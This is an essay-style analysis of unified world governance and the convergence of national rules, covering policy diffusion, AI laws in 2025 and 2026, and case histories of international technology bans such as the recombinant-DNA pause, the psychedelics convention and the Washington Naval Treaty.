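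In the American example, internal variety also protected slavery, which the Southern states used their autonomy to keep. A war that killed more than 600,000 people settled whether those states could leave. Before the war, the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials in free states to help return people who had escaped slavery. Crossing a state border no longer protected them, so thousands went on to Canada, where the law did not apply.

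A right of secession would be the strongest restraint on the centre if provinces could use it. The Soviet constitution gave every republic that right, but for decades any republic that tried to leave would have faced the army. The republics left in 1991, when the centre was too weak to stop them. Britain left the European Union under a clause in the union's treaty, but the union had no army to stop it. Secession would also defeat the purpose of unification if a province left to build a forbidden weapon. By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent threats to its supremacy, so a world order whose members could leave and arm themselves would not be a singleton.

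In a singleton, then, variety depends on what the ruling agency wants. Bostrom describes one that would go almost unnoticed, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and leaving its inhabitants to pursue their own goals. It might even increase diversity if that served its aims. It would have good reason to, since separate societies would expose mistakes that the agency could not find by itself. But their value as a check comes from the cases where the agency is sure they are wrong, so it has to leave them alone even then. It can promise to do so, but no outside power can enforce the promise.

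### Space as a new outside

Settlements beyond Earth could again give a unified world a place outside its control, but only under several conditions. The settlements would have to be hard for Earth to conquer and able to survive without its supplies, which it could otherwise withhold to make them obey. People, or at least messages, would have to travel between the settlements and Earth for anyone on Earth to benefit. Earth's government would also have to let the first settlers leave with their equipment, since it would control every launch site.

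A Martian town of ten thousand people could not make its own microchips or most of its own medicines. It would be more like Tasmania, small and isolated, than like the Dutch Republic, and it would need Earth's technology until it was large enough to develop its own. Its inhabitants would also depend on whoever ran the air supply, so it might be a poor refuge for dissenters. The town could still be valuable early on by doing research that Earth's regulators had banned, if the work needed only a few specialists and a laboratory. It could radio the results to Earth in less than half an hour.

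Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that independent colonies would bring back the dangers of anarchy on a larger scale. A society that can deflect asteroids from Earth can also aim one at it. Settlers on different worlds might lose any sense of kinship, and arms control between them would be difficult. He would therefore put off colonising other worlds and use space mainly to protect Earth. Bostrom also worries that a race among settlers to claim territory might use up resources that everyone could have shared.

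How serious the danger is depends on whether attack or defence is easier over such distances. Assadi notes that local authorities can ignore competitive pressure where defence has a strong advantage. Defence might have that advantage between Earth and colonies around distant stars. People could then pursue ideas in the colonies that were blocked on Earth, without the colonies threatening Earth much. But Earth's rulers would also feel little pressure to change, because they could safely fall behind. Closer colonies would put more pressure on them and be more dangerous to Earth.

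A world government that wanted self-sufficient space settlements to protect innovation would have to work toward them while its technology was still advancing. None exists yet, and building one will probably take many decades of progress in rockets, closed life support and small-scale manufacturing. A society that had already stagnated would be very unlikely to make that progress.

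## How national rules converge without a world government

Independent countries can remove the exit option without intending to if they all adopt the same restriction. Robin Hanson raised this puzzle in his 2020 Overcoming Bias post *The World Forager Elite*. He had just written about *Where Is My Flying Car?*, a book that blames American attitudes and regulation for stifling nuclear power and aviation, and he wondered how one country's rules could do that when dozens of others were free to ignore them. If countries compete, a technology that one gives up should look more attractive to the rest, yet the rest often restrict it too.

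### Hanson's world elite

Hanson argues that national rules converge because influential people around the world talk to one another, reach a consensus and press their governments to follow it. Experts take part, but the wider elite can overrule them or pick the contrarians it prefers. He compares this to how forager bands settled disputes through gossip. Nobody gave orders, but some people had far more prestige than others, and anyone who ignored the consensus lost status.

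Regulators go along with common policies because they get much more of the blame for a failure if they were doing something unusual. Suppose a regulator gets 1 unit of blame when a common policy fails and 5 when an unusual one fails. A common policy that fails 20 per cent of the time then brings 0.2 units of expected blame, while an unusual policy that fails only 10 per cent of the time brings 0.5. A self-protective regulator would prefer the unusual policy only if it failed less than 4 per cent of the time. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a regulator can reject a better policy without being ignorant or corrupt.

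Hanson adds John Nye's suggestion that the few countries able to pursue a new technology write the first rules, and that regulators elsewhere are then reluctant to defy them. If so, only three or four of the fifty decisions in the earlier model may be independent, with the rest copied from them.

He has two reasons for thinking that regulators copy one another. The policies they share often look wrong to him when he examines them, and regulators have sometimes all changed course together without strong new evidence. The first reason depends on how well he judges the policies. The second is better, though a shared event can also make everyone change at once. One reader of his post offered a simpler explanation for aviation: after a crash, bereaved families and their lawyers demand that politicians do something. Countries with similar crashes and politics might then end up with similar rules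 even if their regulators never spoke.

### Why governments follow one another

Political scientists call the wider phenomenon policy diffusion, in which a government's choice depends on what other governments have already chosen. In their introduction to a collection of papers on the spread of markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) distinguish four mechanisms and suggest how to detect each.

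| Mechanism | Why a government follows | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A stronger country or a lender threatens it or pays it | Countries that depend on the stronger party adopt what that party favours |
| Competition | It fears losing investment or exports | It follows its closest economic rivals |
| Learning | Results elsewhere change its beliefs | Adoption rises after measurable success abroad |
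| Emulation | The policy has become what respectable countries do | It follows its advisers or countries it identifies with, whether or not the policy has worked |

The elite consensus Hanson describes is mainly emulation, driven by fear of blame. Research partly supports him. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons later found strong evidence for both competition and emulation, and concluded that fully rational learning requires more information than governments have. Learning can also be one-sided. Lee and Strang's study of rich countries that cut their public workforces found that governments responded to evidence that cuts helped the economy but heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it.

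Politicians also learn what wins votes. *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2017) describes how 65.4 per cent of voters in the Swiss canton of Ticino approved a ban on the burqa, which hardly anyone there wore except rich tourists. Politicians in other cantons soon proposed bans of their own. They had learned that the policy was popular, but not that it solved a problem.

This literature also suggests why competition between countries often fails to get restrictions on a technology lifted. Simmons and colleagues point out that governments respond to competition when a policy affects trade or investment fairly soon, and that the longer the effect takes, the less likely they are to give up a rule they like. A tax cut may attract a company within a year or two, but permission for a new kind of reactor may take fifteen years to bring any benefit, and the minister who gave it may have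 left office by then.

Competition can even leave strict rules in place for a long time. While rival countries all regulate equally heavily, no firm gains by moving, so no government faces pressure to relax its rules. The pressure begins when one country relaxes its own, for whatever reason.

Most of the policies in these studies removed restrictions. Democracies rose from under 30 per cent of countries in 1980 to almost 60 per cent in 2000, while governments sold state companies and opened their economies to foreign capital. Governments can therefore copy each other in lifting restrictions as quickly as in imposing them. That makes the first country to depart from a common rule especially valuable, because others may follow it.

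### Large markets and scarce inputs

A rule can spread even if no other government adopts it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the best-known version of this the Brussels effect in 2012. A company that sells in the European Union has to meet EU rules there, and it applies them everywhere if making a separate product for other markets would cost more than it saved. Bradford's conditions for the effect are a large market, regulators able and willing to enforce strict rules, a target that cannot easily move away (consumers rather than capital, for example), and a product or process that the company cannot cheaply divide between markets. Apple's switch to the USB-C charging port fits these conditions well. EU law required the port on new phones from the end of 2024, and Apple put it on iPhones worldwide in 2023.

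Rules also converge this way inside countries. Gilardi and Wasserfallen describe the "California effect", a term that comes from the case of American carmakers who built to California's strict emission standards to avoid losing the state's buyers.

A large market's rules can discourage the use of a technology abroad as well as shape products. In 2002 Zambia refused genetically modified maize as food aid during a severe food shortage, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe. But the United States, Argentina and eventually Brazil grew modified crops on a huge scale, so Europe's reluctance reduced the market for these crops but did not eliminate it.

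Control of a scarce input works more directly, through coercion that requires no consensus. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines that print the most advanced computer chips. From 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, refused to license their export to China. This subjected Chinese chipmakers to a restriction that their own government opposed.

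### Reactors and supersonic airliners

Nuclear power is Hanson's leading example, though he acknowledges that its closeness to nuclear weapons may have led the major powers to put unusual pressure on other countries. In 1976, for example, South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant for separating plutonium after the United States objected.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that American rules also held back research elsewhere. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which began work in 1975, tightened its requirements until new plants in the United States became uneconomical. Countries that still build reactors mostly use types developed before 1970. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, which produces 2 megawatts of heat, is based on a 7-megawatt one that ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. China's small pebble-bed plant, which began producing power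 in 2021, follows a German reactor that started up in 1967.

Policy on building reactors, however, has varied widely. France began a programme in 1974 that eventually supplied about three-quarters of its electricity. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany shut its last ones in 2023. China has built more than fifty since 2000. Not every country adopted the American restrictions, though a shortage of new designs may have spread.

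AI Impacts attributes that shortage to innovation clustering in a few places. Such clusters are hard to build, and if regulation crushes one, it usually doesn't reappear in another country. Countries that flout international norms also tend not to attract innovators. Another plausible explanation is that a nuclear plant costs billions, and a utility spending that much would rather buy a design that has already worked. Under either explanation, a country's permissive rules are of little use if nobody there can do the work.

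Supersonic flight is a clearer case of similar rules. The United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land in 1973, three years before Concorde began carrying passengers, and many European countries had bans too. These countries shared a reason, which was that voters would hate the noise, and they did not need to copy one another to see it. When the American government subjected Oklahoma City to about eight sonic booms a day for six months in 1964, roughly a quarter of the residents questioned said they could not learn to live with them.

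The Soviet Union did allow supersonic flights over land. Its Tupolev Tu-144 carried passengers between Moscow and Alma-Ata from November 1977, but the aircraft was unreliable, and the service ended within seven months. In any case, a few permissive countries could not supply enough routes to pay for a new airliner.

The American rule had a sensible purpose, but its form discouraged research that might have made it unnecessary. It prohibits a speed instead of a level of noise, so for half a century it gave engineers no reason to design a quieter supersonic aircraft. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban and write a noise standard.

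### Cloning and the fourteen-day limit

After Scottish scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Britain did so in 2001. As Hanson notes, China's health ministry banned it in 2003, though many people had expected China to defy the consensus.

The United States is the surprising exception, because Congress never banned human cloning and many states have no ban either. Yet nobody has produced a verified human clone there or anywhere else. In 2018, Chinese scientists reported cloning two macaques, which took 79 embryos and 21 surrogate mothers. Doctors could hardly justify such a failure rate in people, and few people want to be cloned anyway. The bans may therefore have had very little effect, so their similarity across countries is poor evidence that an elite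 suppresses valuable technologies.

Governments that agreed about cloning babies disagreed about cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. China and Britain voted against it because they wanted to permit the research.

The fourteen-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory looks much more like copying. An American advisory board proposed it in 1979, a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984, and Britain made it law in 1990. At least a dozen countries followed. A limit near that point has a biological reason, since a structure called the primitive streak appears at about fourteen days, and soon afterwards an embryo can no longer split into twins. But other stages of development would have served as well, and countries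 choosing separately would probably not have settled on the same day so often. A few countries chose differently. Germany prohibits research that destroys embryos, and Switzerland does not let scientists make stem cells from embryos more than seven days old.

For over thirty years, the 14-day limit on growing human embryos did not restrict scientists in practice, because they could not keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016 two teams reached twelve or thirteen days and stopped because of the rule. The consensus then began to loosen. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket prohibition in 2021. The Dutch Health Council recommended a limit of 28 days in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator did the same in 2024. Regulators deserve credit for reconsidering the rule once it began to restrict research, but the Dutch and British bodies again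 converged on a single number.

### Covid policies and Hanson's other 2020 examples

The pandemic provides the best measurements of governments following one another. According to USI's *COVID-19, and the pressure to emulate*, four measures, including school closures and lockdowns, spread to about 80 per cent of the mostly rich countries in the OECD within two weeks in March 2020. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, found that other countries' actions strongly influenced decisions to adopt them. An earlier version, *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of Covid-19 policies*, reports that infections, deaths and intensive-care capacity predicted those decisions only weakly. *Contagious COVID-19 Policies* used daily data from around the world and found that governments imitated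 their neighbours, their political peers and countries that shared their language.

These results fit Hanson's account well, but they do not show that the measures were mistaken. Sebhatu and colleagues expressly leave aside whether any of them worked. A government with few cases might also learn something useful when a neighbour whose outbreak is a week ahead closes its schools. There were also exceptions, such as Sweden, which kept schools open for younger children. People everywhere used it as a comparison in arguments about lockdowns. Policies later diverged further, as China continued to suppress every outbreak until December 2022 and most other countries gave up trying.

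Hanson also wrote in 2020 that authorities everywhere had rejected three alternatives and would not allow even small experiments with them. One was variolation, deliberately infecting people with a small dose of the virus to make them immune. No government is known to have tried it. Another was cheap, fast tests that are less reliable than laboratory ones. His claim about the tests proved wrong fairly quickly. Slovakia used them on most of its population in autumn 2020, and from April 2021 anyone in England could have two free tests a week.

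The third was the challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers. A British ethics committee approved one on 16 February 2021. The Health Research Authority's *COVID-19 human challenge studies* (2022) reports that 36 people received nose drops containing the virus. Eighteen became infected, 16 of them with symptoms, and all 36 finished the study healthy. The researchers learned how soon symptoms appear, how people shed the virus and how well the quick tests detect it.

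So Britain did break ranks, but too late for the trial to speed up the first vaccines. The Royal Free Hospital, where the trial took place, announced the approval in the same week that the country reached its target of offering a first vaccine dose to 15 million people. The international establishment helped as well as hindered. The ethics committee trained on World Health Organization guidance, and a later joint workshop with that organisation described the committee's approach as a model of good practice.

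Hanson's claim about prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, has held up less well. In 2020 he wrote that regulation seemed to block public markets on interesting topics almost everywhere, but people in Britain had long been able to bet on elections. In the United States, the National Law Review reports, a federal court ruled in 2024 that the company Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress were not "gaming". The federal derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, later became much friendlier to such markets.

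American states are now fighting over sports contracts, which they regard as unlicensed betting. At least eleven have taken enforcement action, according to S&P Global. Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Stays Free of New Jersey Regs With Appeals Court Win* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled for Kalshi against New Jersey on 6 April 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Prediction Markets at a Crossroads* (2026) reports that a federal court in Nevada had withdrawn an order protecting the company in November 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in August that a conflicting appeals ruling would probably bring the question before the Supreme Court, which might then decide it in June 2027. Outside the United States, France and Singapore have restricted access to Polymarket, another large platform.

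The companies here gained more freedom to operate by arguing that a permissive national regulator should override stricter local ones. In this case, more central power would mean more innovation, at least as long as the national regulator remains permissive.

Hanson's oldest example is radio spectrum. He says that the United States abandoned a workable system of property rights in the 1920s for political control, and that nearly every other country copied it for decades. New Zealand, a small country, broke with that approach about sixty years later, in 1989, by creating tradable rights to use frequencies, and Guatemala went further in 1996. The United States began auctioning licences in 1994, and many other countries then did the same.

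### Whether the world has one culture

Hanson has since built these observations into a larger theory of cultural decline. In a passage that readers quote at Overcoming Bias, he writes that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a "single dominant elite world monoculture". *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises his worry that, with few cultures left and less war and famine to eliminate the ones that do badly, harmful changes can accumulate uncorrected. Hanson replied there that because the culture is so global, its fall would probably be widely destructive.

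Survey evidence points in the other direction. The World Values Survey has questioned representative samples since 1981, with over 400,000 respondents in the 76 countries that have taken part more than once. Forty questions about values appeared in all seven rounds up to 2022, and on 27 of them countries' average answers grew further apart. The spread of those averages rose by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality can be justified, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for whether children should learn obedience. In the first Australian survey, 39 per cent of people named obedience as an important quality in a child, compared with 32 per cent in the first Pakistani survey. By the latest surveys, the Australian figure had fallen to 18 per cent and the Pakistani figure had risen to 49 per cent.

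The divergence is mainly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries have grown more alike, so the result looks more like several regional cultures than one for each country. *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* adds that differences between the rice-growing and wheat-growing parts of China widened between 1990 and 2020. It suggests that wealth gives people more choice, which they use to live by the values they already have.

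The survey's forty questions cannot cover everything people value, and the countries taking part changed from round to round. Among the 33 countries with data for each decade, values diverged between the 1990s and the 2000s but not measurably after that.

A more basic problem is that the survey covers whole populations, while Hanson's claim is about elites. Both could be right, since Pakistani and Australian voters may be moving apart while their health ministers attend the same conferences and read the same journals. Other research has found that in many parts of the world, more educated people are culturally closer to Americans, roughly as Hanson would expect. A proper test would compare how senior officials in different countries would regulate particular technologies, and repeat the comparison over time. The value surveys do suggest that an elite consensus may be fragile in democracies,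 where voters can replace the people who hold it.

### Laws on artificial intelligence in 2025 and 2026

Governments have recently been writing AI laws, so we can watch this process as it happens. The European Union adopted the first broad AI law in 2024, and many people expected its rules to spread abroad through the Brussels effect. Some ideas did spread. South Korea's law, which took effect in January 2026, also puts special duties on high-impact uses. California in 2025 and then New York passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the EU has much the same requirements for the most capable general models.

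But the penalties and the politics differ greatly. The EU law allows fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, while South Korea's allows only about 20,000 dollars. Japan's 2025 law has no penalties. China has specific rules, including ones on chatbots that imitate people and on labelling AI-generated content. Britain has no general AI law, and the United States has no federal one. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

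The EU then postponed its strictest general duties, which cover high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The EU did this because the technical standards were late and because European leaders feared falling behind the United States and China. The same amendment added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

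Here competition is loosening a restriction, as Hanson assumed it should when he posed his puzzle. AI may differ from nuclear power because investors can move money into it within months and politicians can see where the money goes. None of these laws forbids developing more capable AI in general, so the exit option has not yet been tested against a strict rule in a leading country.

### Telling agreement from copying

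When fifty countries have identical laws, their governments may each have studied the question and reached the same answer, or one may have studied it and the other forty-nine copied the result. Copying doesn't determine whether a rule is good, but it makes the agreement much weaker evidence that the rule is right, for the reason Clemen and Winkler gave about correlated experts.

To tell whether countries copied a rule, researchers can look first at whether it fits local conditions. A government that decides for itself should act sooner if its hospitals are fuller, so the weak link between intensive-care capacity and Covid measures suggests that governments copied one another. Shared arbitrary details are also evidence of copying. A biological fact may lead many countries to set some limit on embryo research, but it is less likely to lead them all to fourteen days. Lawyers can also check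 the wording of statutes for copied passages.

Perhaps a better test is how governments respond to unwelcome evidence. If regulators are learning, a policy's failure abroad should discourage them from adopting it about as much as an equally clear success would encourage them. Lee and Strang found that governments cutting their workforces did not behave this way. Nobody seems to have run the same test on restrictions of new technology. It would require a record of how such restrictions turned out in different places and when each government changed its position.

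Governments may adopt similar rules at the same time because they are reacting to the same events, not because they are copying one another. A virus can reach many countries in the same month, and a televised accident can frighten voters far from where it happened. Researchers can partly allow for this by checking whether each government acted after events in its own country or after its closest peers had acted.

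To find out whether the common rule was right, people need results from a country that did something different, such as Sweden in 2020 or Guatemala in 1996. Even a perfect test for copying would not answer that question. Hanson observes that policy now varies far more over time than between places, so people may often be able to compare the rule only with past policies.

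## How long international technology bans last

When every country has the same restriction, a blocked inventor can only wait for it to end. Governments and scientists have agreed on international bans before, which gives some evidence of how long the wait might be. A few of these bans were moratoriums, or halts presented as temporary, while others had no end date. Both kinds risk ossification, in which a restriction persists after the reasons for it have weakened or gone.

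The table lists eight well-known cases. Geoengineering, in the last row, means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale, such as by releasing sulphate particles to cool the planet.

| Restriction | Start | Legal form | Stated duration | Exit terms | What happened | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant-DNA pause | July 1974 | Open letter from scientists | Until better knowledge of the hazards or adequate containment | Voluntary throughout | A conference lifted most of it in February 1975 | Over after 7 months; safety rules remain |
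| Washington Naval Treaty | Signed February 1922, in force August 1923 | Treaty among five powers | To 31 December 1936, then open-ended | Two years' notice by one party ends it for all | Japan gave notice in December 1934 | Ended 31 December 1936 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Signed May 1972, in force October 1972 | Treaty between the US and the Soviet Union | Unlimited | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The US gave notice in December 2001 | Ended June 2002 |
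| Biological Weapons Convention | Opened April 1972, in force March 1975 | Treaty | Unlimited | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The Soviet Union violated it in secret; nobody has withdrawn | In force, 189 parties |
| Convention on Psychotropic Substances | Signed February 1971, in force August 1976 | Treaty with lists of drugs | Unlimited | Written notice, effective the next January or the one after | Research on psychedelics dwindled, then revived from 1990 | In force; LSD and psilocybin still on the strictest list |
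| Commercial whaling moratorium | Adopted July 1982, effective from the 1985/86 season | Amendment under a 1946 treaty | Open-ended, with a review due by 1990 | Formal objection, or withdrawal from the treaty at mid-year | Norway objected; Iceland and later Japan left | In force; Norway and Japan hunt outside it |
| Antarctic mining ban | Signed October 1991, in force January 1998 | Protocol to the Antarctic Treaty | Unlimited | Hardly any before a possible review in 2048 | No mining | In force |
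| Geoengineering decision | October 2010 | Non-binding decision under the biodiversity convention | Until there is an adequate scientific basis | None needed | A few small private releases | Still stands |

Three of the eight bans have ended, after seven months, thirteen years and thirty years. The eight have been in force for about 230 years in total, so they have ended at a rate of about 1.3 per cent a year. This method counts the years of the five bans still running, and averaging only the three that ended would understate how long such bans last. The rate implies an average life of 77 years and is close to the 1 per cent in the earlier model of fifty states. With only three endings, however, the true rate could easily lie anywhere from 0.3 to 3.8 per cent, which would make the average life anything from 26 to about 370 years.

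The choice of cases is a bigger problem than their number. These are famous examples rather than a random sample, and two of them, whaling and mining, are old activities, not new technologies. The list also omits bans that governments proposed but never adopted. Britain wanted to abolish submarines at the conference that produced the naval treaty, but France refused. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work, and the Soviet Union rejected it. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have not produced a treaty. The leading powers were prepared to give up most of the technologies in the table, so it probably overstates how long a ban would last on something they badly wanted. The choice of famous cases also creates some bias the other way, because bans on things nobody wants, such as the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons,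 attract little attention.

### Time limits and withdrawal in ordinary treaties

*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2020) covers treaties more broadly, using a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. They date from 1925 to 2004 and deal with economics, the environment, human rights and security. The typical agreement has a time limit. More than 80 per cent of the economic agreements have one, as do just over half of the environmental ones.

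Most agreements also let members leave early. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found that 70 per cent of agreements in the same sample allow withdrawal and 19 per cent have an escape clause, which lets a state set aside an obligation without leaving. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, have no time limit, withdrawal clause or escape clause.

Koremenos attributes the time limits to uncertainty. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement divided exports into national quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. An agreement for a few years suited both sides because they knew they could renegotiate. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in 1962 to 30.8 per cent in 1983, but cooperation continued. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), Koremenos judges that 60 per cent of the sampled agreements dealt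 with highly uncertain conditions, and finds that time limits are much more common among them. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* adds that states use time limits more when they are more risk-averse.

Time limits may also make agreement easier to reach. According to *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), negotiations took twice as long when the agreement had no time limit, presumably because a bad bargain would last longer. But difficult subjects might both take longer to negotiate and produce permanent treaties, so time limits may not explain the whole difference.

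On this reasoning, a ban on a poorly understood technology is an ideal candidate for a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless it is renewed. Yet none of the eight restrictions had one. The naval treaty had an end date but would have continued past it if nobody had given notice, and the whaling moratorium had only a review date. The pattern may be wider, since *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed eight arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with stated criteria for ending the whole treaty.

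Withdrawal clauses are common, and negotiators face a trade-off in writing them. Easy exit encourages more states to join and to promise more, but makes each less willing to rely on the others. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 per cent, had lost a member. The share was 14 per cent for treaties from 1945 to 1949, so more treaties lose members as they age, though some of these exits were administrative, such as replacing an old labour convention with a revised one.

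Countries therefore nearly always keep a legal right to leave and seldom use it. If an international ban is no longer justified, they usually stay for non-legal reasons, because they would lose something else by leaving, such as allies, trade or reputation, or because nobody at home cares enough to raise the matter.

Repealing a ban frees every country at once, while withdrawal normally frees only the country that leaves. Withdrawal is still enough to allow innovation in a technology that one permissive state can develop alone.

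### A pause that lasted seven months

The 1974 halt to recombinant-DNA research was narrower than its reputation suggests. A committee of American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes one that gave bacteria resistance genes their species did not already have, and another that linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. The committee also urged caution, but not a halt, in joining animal DNA to plasmids. It asked that the pause last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading.

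The Asilomar conference lifted most of the pause the following February. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work go ahead under four levels of precautions, matched to the estimated risk. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke in the laboratory. At the highest, they worked behind air locks at negative pressure and showered on the way out. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, which the participants expected to improve safety by many orders of magnitude.

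A few experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning genes for toxins, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that made a harmful product. Berg and his colleagues called their risk ratings interim and expected later evidence to raise some and lower others.

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this scheme into guidelines. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, write that every institution receiving the agency's money had to comply and that private companies complied voluntarily. As experience accumulated, the agency relaxed the guidelines in some areas and added to them in others. Human insulin made by engineered bacteria reached patients in 1982.

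The pause was short partly because it stopped only a small part of the field, so little was needed to replace it. The scientists it restrained could also lift it themselves, and they badly wanted to do the work. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. The containment levels also helped shorten the pause by giving people who were worried about the research a way to accept it.

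A dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, helps separate these explanations. In July 1976 the city council, alarmed by a laboratory that Harvard was planning, stopped the riskier kinds of recombinant-DNA research within the city. After a panel of local residents studied the question, the council let the work proceed in February 1977 under a city ordinance slightly stricter than the national guidelines. This ban also lasted seven months, even though scientists did not control it. The safety rules that replaced the ban may therefore have mattered more than who was in charge.

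Ending the pause quickly did no harm, partly by luck. Imperiale and Casadevall conclude that the fears expressed at Asilomar were greatly overstated, but the participants could not have known that in 1975. Eager scientists might have lifted the pause just as fast if the danger had been real.

### Psychedelic research after 1971

The Convention on Psychotropic Substances has always allowed research. Its members must ban drugs on Schedule I, its strictest list, except for scientific and very limited medical purposes, by authorised people in institutions that the government controls or has approved. The list includes LSD, mescaline and psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. Psychiatrists had been testing such drugs since the 1950s, mainly as treatments for alcoholism, anxiety and depression. By one common estimate, they had treated about 40,000 patients with them by the mid-1960s.

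That work was already shrinking when diplomats met in Vienna in 1971. A 1962 American law required drug companies to prove that their products worked, and early LSD studies could rarely prove this. Sandoz, the Swiss company that made LSD, stopped distributing it in 1965 as recreational use spread. The United States placed the drug under its own strictest legal controls in 1970. By the late 1970s almost nobody was giving psychedelics to patients in authorised studies, although a Dutch psychiatrist, Jan Bastiaans, continued to treat concentration-camp survivors with LSD into the 1980s.

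Research on people resumed in the United States in 1990, when Rick Strassman gave the psychedelic DMT to volunteers in New Mexico after about two years of applications. A psilocybin study at Johns Hopkins University attracted wide attention in 2006, and larger trials followed. In 2012 two researchers in Norway, Teri Krebs and Pål-Ørjan Johansen, pooled the results of six randomised trials of LSD for alcoholism, which doctors had carried out more than forty years earlier on 536 patients in all. At the first follow-up, 59 per cent of those who had taken a full dose were drinking less harmfully, compared with 38 per cent of the others.

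The trials were small by modern standards, and patients can usually tell whether they have been given LSD. Newer evidence is also mixed. Australia has let specially authorised psychiatrists prescribe psilocybin and MDMA since July 2023, but the American drug regulator rejected MDMA therapy in August 2024 and asked for another trial. The benefits of the lost treatments may turn out to be modest. Still, doctors were asking in 1965 whether LSD helped alcoholics, and nobody has yet settled the question with a large modern trial.

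The British pharmacologist David Nutt complained in 2013 that this restriction was worse than American limits on stem-cell research because it affected the whole world. He was right about its reach, but it is hard to say how much of the delay the convention caused, because national laws, the shortage of funds, the drugs' reputation and LSD's expired patent also held research back. Countries could authorise such research without leaving the convention, as the Netherlands did for Bastiaans and the United States eventually did for Strassman.

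Research could restart piecemeal because it required only one regulator's permission. Moving a drug out of Schedule I, by contrast, requires a two-thirds majority of the 53 members of a United Nations commission, and LSD and psilocybin have stayed there for over fifty years. The commission added MDMA to Schedule I in 1986, on the recommendation of an expert committee that also urged countries to support research on it. The committee's chairman thought the listing was premature.

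### A naval treaty that any member could end

The Washington Naval Treaty limited weapons its members already had and larger ones they were planning. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed it on 6 February 1922, according to the text printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), and it took effect when they deposited their ratifications in August 1923. Japan accepted a limit of three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to the British Empire. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches, and the members agreed to build almost none for ten years.

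These limits held for over a decade, and naval engineers worked on what the treaty still allowed. All the larger navies built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit, and some of Japan's secretly exceeded it. The Americans and the Japanese converted unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, as the treaty permitted. Restricting one type of ship thus shifted money to carriers, which proved more important in the next war. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller ships.

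Many Japanese officers had resented the ratio from the start, and they gained influence after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. According to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, a state that expects to grow stronger gives up more by committing to present terms, so before joining it will often demand a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out. Japan did not get the ratio it wanted, but the treaty allowed it to withdraw.

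On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty. Time magazine reported that the whole world had long expected this. Notice from any one member ended the treaty for all five after two years, and the members had to meet within a year to discuss what would follow. At the London meeting, Japan demanded a fleet as large as America's, and it walked out in January 1936.

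The United States, Britain and France then signed a new treaty meant to last until the end of 1942. It limited the size of individual ships but not of whole fleets, and its members could exceed the limits if an outsider did. They raised the maximum for a battleship to 45,000 tons in 1938, and war made the treaty irrelevant the next year. Japan had by then begun the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with guns of just over 18 inches. In this case, the exit option helped a government that was preparing for conquest, though it also gave other countries two years' warning.

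### Leaving in secret

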